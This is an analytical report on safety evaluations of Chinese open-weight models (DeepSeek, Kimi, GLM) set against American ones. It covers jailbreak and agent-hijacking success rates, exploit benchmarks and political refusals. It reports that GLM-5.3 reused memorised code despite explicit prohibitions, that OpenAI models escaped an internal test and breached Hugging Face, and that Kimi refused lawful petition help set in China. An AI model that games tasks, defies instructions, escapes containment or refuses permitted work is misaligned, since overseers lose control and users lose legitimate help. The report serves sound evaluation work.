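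The report directly supports a comparison between developers. Under a well-known jailbreak, DeepSeek's models gave far more help with malicious requests than four models from two American companies did, and under ordinary questioning they repeated more of Beijing's claims. It is an inference that a DeepSeek model's political positions hold up more firmly than its refusals of hazardous requests, and a further inference that political control caused those refusals to be weak.

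The DeepSeek model that CAISI called the most secure, R1-0528, is also the one it later called the most censored. If political training came at the expense of protection against misuse, one might expect the opposite. This evidence is weak, because it covers only three models and even R1-0528 failed 94 percent of the time, but it doesn't point towards a trade-off.

### Lutnick's statement and the critics

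Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the report as a national victory. In a statement on NIST's page, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI".

CAISI tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, so its results don't support broad claims about foreign AI. It also ran the models from their weights, and DeepSeek has no control over downloaded copies. The researchers were more careful than Lutnick and, according to Daily Security Review, called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

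Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the evaluation would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids".

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes "uncensored" open models and so has a stake in how governments treat them. Some of Hartford's objections are good, but others don't match what CAISI did.

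Hartford's main complaint is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, and blurs the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloaded weights, which don't. That is a fair reply to people who took the report as proof of espionage. CAISI also highlighted downloads, which had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, and many of the people who downloaded the models may never send DeepSeek any data. But the jailbreaking and hijacking results don't depend on spying. CAISI got them by testing the weights, so they apply most directly to people who run the model themselves.

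Hartford also writes that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but CAISI did test gpt-oss, which refused most of the jailbroken requests. Hartford could more reasonably object that gpt-oss was the only open-weight model from outside China that CAISI tested. CAISI left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. In Cisco's test, Llama had done almost as badly as R1. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. Hartford and CAISI could both be right if Hartford had a different jailbreak in mind.

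The charge that CAISI used secret benchmarks is only partly right. CAISI used both public benchmarks and private ones that it built with universities and other federal agencies. AgentDojo and the main tests of coding, science and mathematics are public. Keeping some questions private stops developers from training their models on them, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning those tests. This matters most for the political test, because a US government body decided which Chinese narratives were misleading.

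Hartford points out that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias, and CAISI's methods don't address this. The low US scores show that these models seldom repeat Beijing's talking points, but not that they are neutral. A similar set of questions about US foreign policy might have produced a comparison less favorable to them.

Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. The essay gives no budget figures, but the explanation is plausible and doesn't involve political control. Hartford also sensibly recommends testing any model before building on it and using a separate model to filter both prompts and responses.

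Other critics questioned the report's cost comparison and its timing. CAISI had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. MEXC noted that this comparison used the prices of hosted services, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware. It added that DeepSeek had recently cut its prices by more than half. Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as the report, which might make some results out of date. These objections affect the economic findings more than the security ones, unless the new model had much better safeguards.

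Ticong, Tom's Hardware and Daily Security Review reported no response from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. Ticong mentioned a separate project in which Huawei and Zhejiang University modified R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei says the modified model blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better than the original. If so, further training can fix at least some of the weakness in R1's weights, though people who download the original don't get that protection.

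## Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 Thinking to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it the same month and called it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, though behind the leading American ones. The published results cover the model's abilities and political slant but include no jailbreaking or hijacking test, so they don't show whether it refuses hazardous requests.

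### Political answers that depend on the language

When CAISI asked its political questions in Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. They agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

These scores come from CAISI's larger set of questions, so they can be fairly compared with R1-0528's score, which was about the same in Chinese, but not with V3.1's 12 percent from September.

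The gap between the languages suggests that political control in Chinese models is not firm everywhere. Asking K2 Thinking the same questions in English instead of Chinese reduces its agreement with party talking points by almost three quarters, without any jailbreak. The slant CAISI measured matters a good deal for Chinese-speaking users anywhere in the world, but hardly at all for a company in Spain or Egypt that builds on the model.

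There are at least two possible causes. Moonshot may have done most of its political training in Chinese, or the model may have picked up the slant from Chinese state media in its training data, as American models apparently did to some extent. CAISI's scores don't distinguish between them.

The low English score is a little surprising, since the Chinese standard requires test questions in every language a service supports. But a company can also rely on filters outside the model. In the March 2025 tests by Ablove and colleagues, Kimi's chat service blocked about as many sensitive questions in English as in Chinese. Those tests used an earlier model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that political control could be much the same in both languages on Moonshot's website and very different between them in the model itself.

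### Matched requests on Kimi K2.6

In April 2026, Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, which tested the model for both dangerous misuse and political censorship, alongside GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Clark discussed this evaluation in *Import AI 454* and relayed that K2.5 showed the same two traits as DeepSeek's models.

Liu and colleagues put their 58 political and 58 other harmful requests to a later version, Kimi K2.6. The table shows the share that each model refused in English, with no jailbreak. The last column shows the share of refusals that the automated search got past by rewording the request, using a separate set of political requests.

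| Model | Refused, political repression | Refused, other harm | Political refusals broken by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% | 15.6% |

Kimi K2.6 refused all 58 of the non-political requests, which covered cybercrime, harassment, illegal goods, copyright, and chemical and biological harm. With a sample that small, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. Even that would be far below the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful responses to 30 percent of plain HarmBench requests a year and a half earlier.

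These results may overstate the improvement. Liu and colleagues took the non-political requests from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023, so any developer could have trained a model on similar ones. All four Chinese models in the study and GPT-5.5 refused every one of these requests, so the results can't show which model would do better on harder or less familiar requests.

The "political" column covers requests to help rig an election, plan a coup or persecute an ethnic minority. Refusing these isn't censorship, and most people would want a model to refuse them. Kimi's 91.4 percent is therefore weak evidence of whether it avoids topics that are sensitive to the Chinese government. Kimi refused two more of these requests than Claude did.

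### The same petition in two countries

The better evidence of political control in the narrower sense is the experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed only the place names and the word for the government. Each request came from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Some citizens wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition drive, boycott or one-day strike. Others wanted to research and write something alone, such as an opinion piece for a local newspaper. The policies at issue ranged from minimum wages to rules on online speech, and half of the citizens supported the government's position.

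Kimi K2.6 refused 61 of 72 of these requests (84.7 percent) when they were set in China and 8 of 72 (11.1 percent) when they were set in another country. It supplied a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

The four American models in the study did this too. As a group, they refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries. Some caution about Chinese politics therefore seems to be common across the industry, but Kimi's rate is nearly four times as high.

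Kimi was also 19 percentage points more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to write alone. It can evidently distinguish the two. When the researchers asked it in Chinese to sort the requests by whether they involved collective action, its labels matched theirs more than 90 percent of the time, and it never refused the task. As in Frank's account, recognising a topic is separate from deciding how to respond to it.

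K2.6 refused lawful political requests about China somewhat less often than plainly harmful ones, which counts against the claim that political refusals are stronger than refusals of harmful requests. But the two rates were close, even though the political requests were harmless.

These results are in English, the language in which CAISI found K2 Thinking "relatively uncensored". The two studies tested different versions, and they also used different measures. CAISI asked for information and counted talking points, while Liu and colleagues asked for practical help and counted refusals. A model could describe the Tiananmen crackdown accurately in English and still refuse to help anyone organise a meeting in Beijing, so a low propaganda score in a language doesn't rule out political control in that language.

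Across the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, about 23 percent of answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly declining it, compared with 2 percent in English. Such an answer might mention official procedures, add heavy qualifications and help only a little. Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for Kimi.

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the four models refused requests about China than the same requests about another country.

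| Language and way of counting | Extra refusals for China |
|---|---|
| English, open refusals only | 62 points |
| Chinese, open refusals only | 18 points |
| Chinese, evasive answers also counted | 32 points |

Counting evasive answers nearly doubles the Chinese figure, but it remains below the English one. CAISI found more political slant in Chinese, whereas the gap in this experiment was larger in English, so the two results together don't support a single ranking of languages by censorship.

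### Rewording and the route to the model

The automated search got past 73.6 percent of Kimi K2.6's political refusals in English, 77.1 percent in French and 84.4 percent in Chinese. The rate was highest in Chinese, even though one would expect Moonshot to have worked hardest in that language. For Claude, the rates were 8.3 percent in English, 17.6 percent in French and 31.9 percent in Chinese. Kimi refuses about as many repression requests as Claude when the user asks plainly, but its refusals are far easier to overcome when the user persists.

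Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran the search only on political requests, so it doesn't show whether Kimi's refusals on weapons or hacking would have held up better or worse. That comparison is the one most needed to test the first claim. The search does show that political refusals in a Chinese model can be frequent but brittle.

Some of the model's apparent refusals may come from Moonshot's servers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 purely financial questions as "high risk" when accessed through Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when the identical requests went through another company's proxy, which passed them on to the same Moonshot system.

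In the refusal rates above, Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform as refusals, and they acknowledge that they can't separate these from the model's own refusals. Some of the 61 refusals could be blocks that a person running the downloaded model would never see. The courteous redirection in the petition example seems more likely to have come from the model itself.

### Kimi K3 and hacking tasks

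Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The weights were not yet public, so the testers presumably used a version served by Moonshot or another host. If Moonshot's outer filters were on, they didn't stop the attempts either. CAISI had tested DeepSeek using downloaded weights, so DeepSeek could reply that its own service was safer. Moonshot may not be able to make that reply here.

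Three things still weaken this finding. It doesn't include a refusal rate. The testers had disabled the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities, so there is no comparison of refusals between the countries. Security professionals also do these tasks, so a model may reasonably attempt to build an exploit for a known browser flaw while refusing a request that states a criminal purpose.

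K3 showed some ability to carry out cyberattacks, though it trailed the leading models in two tests. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and attempts were not penalized for setting off alarms. In a test on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

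*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3's official weights on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter, which changes the figures considerably. K3 refused 86.5 percent of unsafe prompts and 4.0 percent of harmless ones. On the StrongREJECT rubric, where 0 means that the model gave no useful harmful help, it scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053. Agarwal worked alone, and the refusal figures in the audit's appendix don't match those in its main text, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The results still suggest that K3 behaves fairly normally when a user simply types a dangerous question, even if it attempts network attacks.

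Other models also show this contrast between questions and tasks. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models from several countries, including Kimi. Overall, the models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The article suggests that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. K3's willingness to attempt a network attack may be an example of the same gap.

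### Political questions to K3

Soon after K3's launch, HRIC asked the model to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party, and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. K3 avoided answering and suggested another topic. When HRIC asked it to evaluate Donald Trump, K3 gave a direct and detailed reply.

Asking K3 for its opinion of both Xi and Trump is a decent control, since both are sitting leaders. It rules out that K3 simply avoids judging politicians. But the test is very small. HRIC's newsletter doesn't give the language, the number of attempts or how the model was accessed, and a chat service that blocks an answer can look much like a model that declines.

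K3 will attack a corporate network, according to the joint assessment, and these results show that it won't discuss Tiananmen. The first finding comes from an agent working through a technical exercise and the second from a handful of ordinary questions. A fair comparison would test both subjects in the same form. In Agarwal's audit, which used ordinary questions for the dangerous subjects, K3 mostly refused those as well.

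The White House soon accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling one of Anthropic's models to build K3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot changed its approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announcing that it had deliberately limited the model's hacking skills. It launched the model on 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters report, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

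Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so their effect can be measured. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

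The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. The version without cuts had scored 57 points higher than K3, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3, which had worried the British and American testers three months earlier.

One likely reason the removal did so little is that it came after K3's original training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking from its original training data would have remained unless Moonshot did something further to remove it. The other reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, finding its errors and working through long tasks will also get better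 at exploiting those errors, even if nobody shows it an attack.

By its own measure, Moonshot kept to its aim, at least among open models. The version without cuts would have scored higher than DeepSeek's rival open model on this test, and the released version scores slightly lower. But that standard is fairly weak, because if every developer promises only not to be the first to go higher, the level that counts as acceptable rises whenever someone does.

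### Removing knowledge and training refusals

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying skill in its weights, so someone who gets past the refusal or trains it away can use the model's full skill. *Guardrails Under Test* says that removing an open-weight model's safeguards is neither difficult nor necessarily expensive.

Removing training data works at an earlier stage. If a model never learned how to do something, no prompt will bring it out, and a user who wants the skill has to supply the material and train the model on it. China's advisory safety framework recommends removing weapons data in this way.

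It works best when the dangerous part is a set of specialised facts that a model couldn't easily work out. Hacking, the subject of Moonshot's announcement about K3.1 Pro, fits that description poorly. Biology may fit it better. In Agarwal's audit, K3 answered 88.9 percent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, compared with 85.0 percent for GPT-4o.

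Removing knowledge also affects every user, whoever is asking. A model trained to refuse can, in principle, turn away a criminal and still help a company check its own systems, but a model that lacks the knowledge can't help either of them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. Any reduction Moonshot makes in a model's hacking score probably also makes the model less useful for that work.

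Moonshot kept refusals rather than replacing them with removal. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for the research organisation FAR.AI. It complied with only 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A simple jailbreak raised that to as much as 99.4 percent.

The first figure agrees with the result for K2.6. Recent Kimi models refuse nearly all overtly harmful requests when users ask plainly, so they no longer fit the description of Chinese models as often helping with weapons or hacking. The second figure shows that these refusals stop few people who set out to defeat them. Only the removal of data makes any difference against those people. If the refusals failed completely, an attacker with tasks like those in Moonshot's test could expect the released model to solve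 81 of 100, compared with 90 or 91 for the version with no data removed.

The week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and would restrict AI tools for discovering software vulnerabilities. The draft, which was open for public comment, cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. There is no evidence that it prompted Moonshot's cuts, and training on that scale must have begun well before. But because Moonshot publishes its weights, it would have reason to care whether the rule's definition of a vulnerability-discovery tool covered a general model that solves 81 percent of exploitation tasks.

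## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find and exploit security flaws. Moonshot took almost the opposite course two months later, when it said it had cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Most of the alarm about Z.ai concerns GLM-5.3. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is more useful for understanding refusals, because CAISI tested it with openly malicious requests, dangerous technical tasks, biology questions and hijacking attacks in a single assessment.

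### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar estimate, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performing about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Weak refusals therefore matter more in GLM-5.2 than they did in R1, which could solve few of CAISI's cyber tasks.

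CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without any external filters, as it did with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The American models kept their providers' filters, so comparing the Chinese models with each other is fairer than comparing them with the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, which covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past security software. It also refused most of them under the public jailbreak that worked best on it. CAISI's graders counted a request as answered only if the response complied fully, so the count could have missed partly useful responses. CAISI therefore also measured how many of the keywords expected in a detailed answer each response contained. With the best jailbreak, GLM-5.2's responses tended to contain fewer of them. A jailbreak can make a model agree to help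 while making its answer worse.

The biology result was less reassuring. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. Here too, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI planted malicious instructions with four different aims in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of placement and aim, it picked the strongest of 31 public attacks using one set of examples, then measured that attack on another set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In CAISI's 2025 tests, attacks on DeepSeek models had worked between a third and half of the time on some tasks.

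CAISI then used an automated system that kept writing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the instructions, with five runs per model, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Still, Z.ai evidently managed to make an agent that is fairly hard to hijack while working under the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek.

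### Stated intent and dangerous tasks

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It works as an agent and can send up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it.

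GLM-5.2 never refused, but ten tasks is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for Cisco's 50 requests, GLM-5.2 could refuse up to about 26 percent of such tasks (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26), and CAISI might still have seen no refusals. The 300 messages make the result a little stronger, because the model had many chances to stop during each task. However, all ten tasks involved one piece of software, so they can't show what GLM-5.2 would do if an attack involved, say, the controls of a power station.

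The same model refused most of the malicious requests but none of the exploit tasks, probably because only the malicious requests stated a bad purpose. A security researcher could have a legitimate reason to request the exploit tasks, as with Kimi K3's hacking tasks. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

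A model that refuses only when it sees bad intent will stop careless or naive users, but not an attacker who gives no reason. If the developer trains it to refuse the task itself, it will also turn away people testing their own systems, because the text of a request often isn't enough to tell them from attackers. A developer can check who the user is instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their most capable hacking models, but this works only while the developer controls access to the model.

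### Why SaferAI found no refusals

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology. (Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses.) SaferAI and CAISI asked for different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests.

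| Test | What the tester asked for | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 30 cyber requests | help with a stated malicious purpose | refused most |
| CAISI, 10 exploit tasks | a working exploit, with no stated purpose | refused none |
| CAISI, biology questions | information on sensitive topics | answered more than US models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks | refused none |

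SaferAI also compared abilities, and put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology. A test of ability needs tasks that a model will attempt, so the tester has little reason to give them a criminal purpose. SaferAI's cyber result therefore probably agrees with CAISI's result on its ten exploit tasks and doesn't show how GLM-5.2 responds to openly malicious requests.

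The biology results are harder to reconcile, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 held back on at least some questions. One likely reason is that CAISI chose sensitive questions, while dual-use tasks can include a lot of ordinary laboratory work. The grading may also have differed. CAISI counted only full compliance, which excludes vague answers, but SaferAI might not have counted those answers as refusals.

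It is fair to say that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's technical tasks, but the model does not help with everything a self-declared criminal asks for.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks, saying it needed to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

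Z.ai said it used one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model itself to reject malicious tasks. Verified users could get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions through a "trusted access" programme. Before the public release, only selected partners could use the model.

Most of these layers depend on Z.ai's servers, and verification protects only functions that people can't get elsewhere. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the refusal training was the only layer of protection included in the download. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's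 new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

The delay may still have helped, because it gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the same tool. Two weeks is short, though. Vetted defenders had been using Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, since its announcement about four months before GLM-5.3.

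### What GLM-5.3 can do

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and clearly worse at turning them into attacks. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent, against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

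Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which scored only 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment. Most of GLM-5.3's improvement therefore seems to come from post-training, in which Z.ai had the model practise longer and more varied tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability improved in much the same way.

Outside testers got ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 that were close to or higher than Z.ai's own. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute and gives CAISI's figure. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains how the company scored the model.

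| Tester | Score out of 16 | Percentage | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | about 8.7 | 54.4% | combined capabilities from three rounds |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 | 52.1% | one try per task |
| CAISI | about 9.8 | about 61% | best of three tries per task |

These scores suggest that Z.ai didn't use the two-week delay to remove much of the model's hacking ability.

The Japanese institute first got the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 scoring only 0.61 out of 16 against GLM-5.2's 2.80. It then found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had not submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how its software passed earlier reasoning back to the model, GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. A tester who had not checked the logs could have called GLM-5.3 harmless, or mistaken the missing submissions for refusals.

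With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of exploitation on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each of the eight. The institute warns that it ran V8 without the protections of a real browser, and that GLM-5.3 may have seen these known flaws in its training data. So the result doesn't show that the model can break into someone's browser or discover new flaws.

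CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

The security research firm Irregular tested whether the GLM models could carry out a whole attack, using scenarios that require a model to get into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when a step fails. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 often completed the early steps but never finished a scenario. In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate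 assessment, although the tests weren't identical.

GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios. By the same calculation as before, it could still refuse up to about 21 percent of such tasks. But the result is consistent with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 on ten exploit tasks, even though the tester was different and the model was newer.

Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 break rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when they explicitly prohibited it. This gives companies a reason to be careful about relying on written instructions to restrict the model, although it isn't a failure to refuse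 a hazardous request. Memory may also inflate scores on tests of known flaws, such as CyberGym. Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too.

### How easily GLM-5.3's safeguards fail

Anthropic reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai describes several layers of protection. Both descriptions can be roughly right, since Z.ai was describing its whole service and most of those layers don't come with the weights.

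Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to its own strongest hacking model, so a finding that open release is dangerous supports both its business and its policy. It also knows its own safeguards better than anyone, which makes its models' perfect record somewhat less informative. However, Irregular saw no refusals either, and FAR.AI had similar success with a simple jailbreak on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The broad finding that GLM-5.3's refusals are easy to get past is therefore believable, even if the exact range depends on Anthropic's setup.

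It's less clear why GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks in CAISI's test while attacks on GLM-5.3 succeeded in Anthropic's. The two tests used different requests and attacks, and a model can resist well-known jailbreaks but fail against other simple ones. GLM-5.3's extra training may also have made it more likely to comply, since training on exploit tasks rewards a model for completing them. DeepSeek's reasoning training seems to have weakened R1's refusals in a similar way. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same attacks on both GLM models.

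Anthropic also reported that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. But Mythos Preview was several months old by then, and Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well behind the newer Mythos 5.

Not everyone accepted Anthropic's warning. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify the model when it first disclosed the attack on its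 own systems.

### The case for permissive models

That attack, in July 2026, became the main example for people who argue that models should refuse fewer cybersecurity requests because this helps defenders. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. When Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models for help, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead.

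Later accounts gave the model a larger role. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion piece by a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, calls the model an "unlikely rescuer". Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack and understand its scope.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a smaller role for GLM-5.2, which helped investigators but didn't detect or stop the attack. The company's existing monitoring system, which used AI to sort security alerts, detected it. GLM-5.2 then helped to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. In hours instead of days, the analysis reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face separately lists the steps that ended the intrusion: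 closing the flaw the attacker had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials.

The American providers' safeguards did hinder the analysis. The team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands from the log, and the safeguards, which block dangerous-looking material, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face also valued running the model on its own machines because stolen credentials and other sensitive data in the log never left the company. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a caveat that broader versions of the story tend to omit.

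Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so this lesson suits its business. The incident also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was trained to refuse less than an American model, because the requests that failed went through commercial services with their own safeguards. An American open-weight model running on Hugging Face's machines might have worked just as well, and the company doesn't say whether it tried one. The team needed a model that would read and explain attack code, which is much less risky than one that will write a new exploit for anybody.

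Some defenders need exploits, for example to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools, not only the organisations that a few American companies select. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

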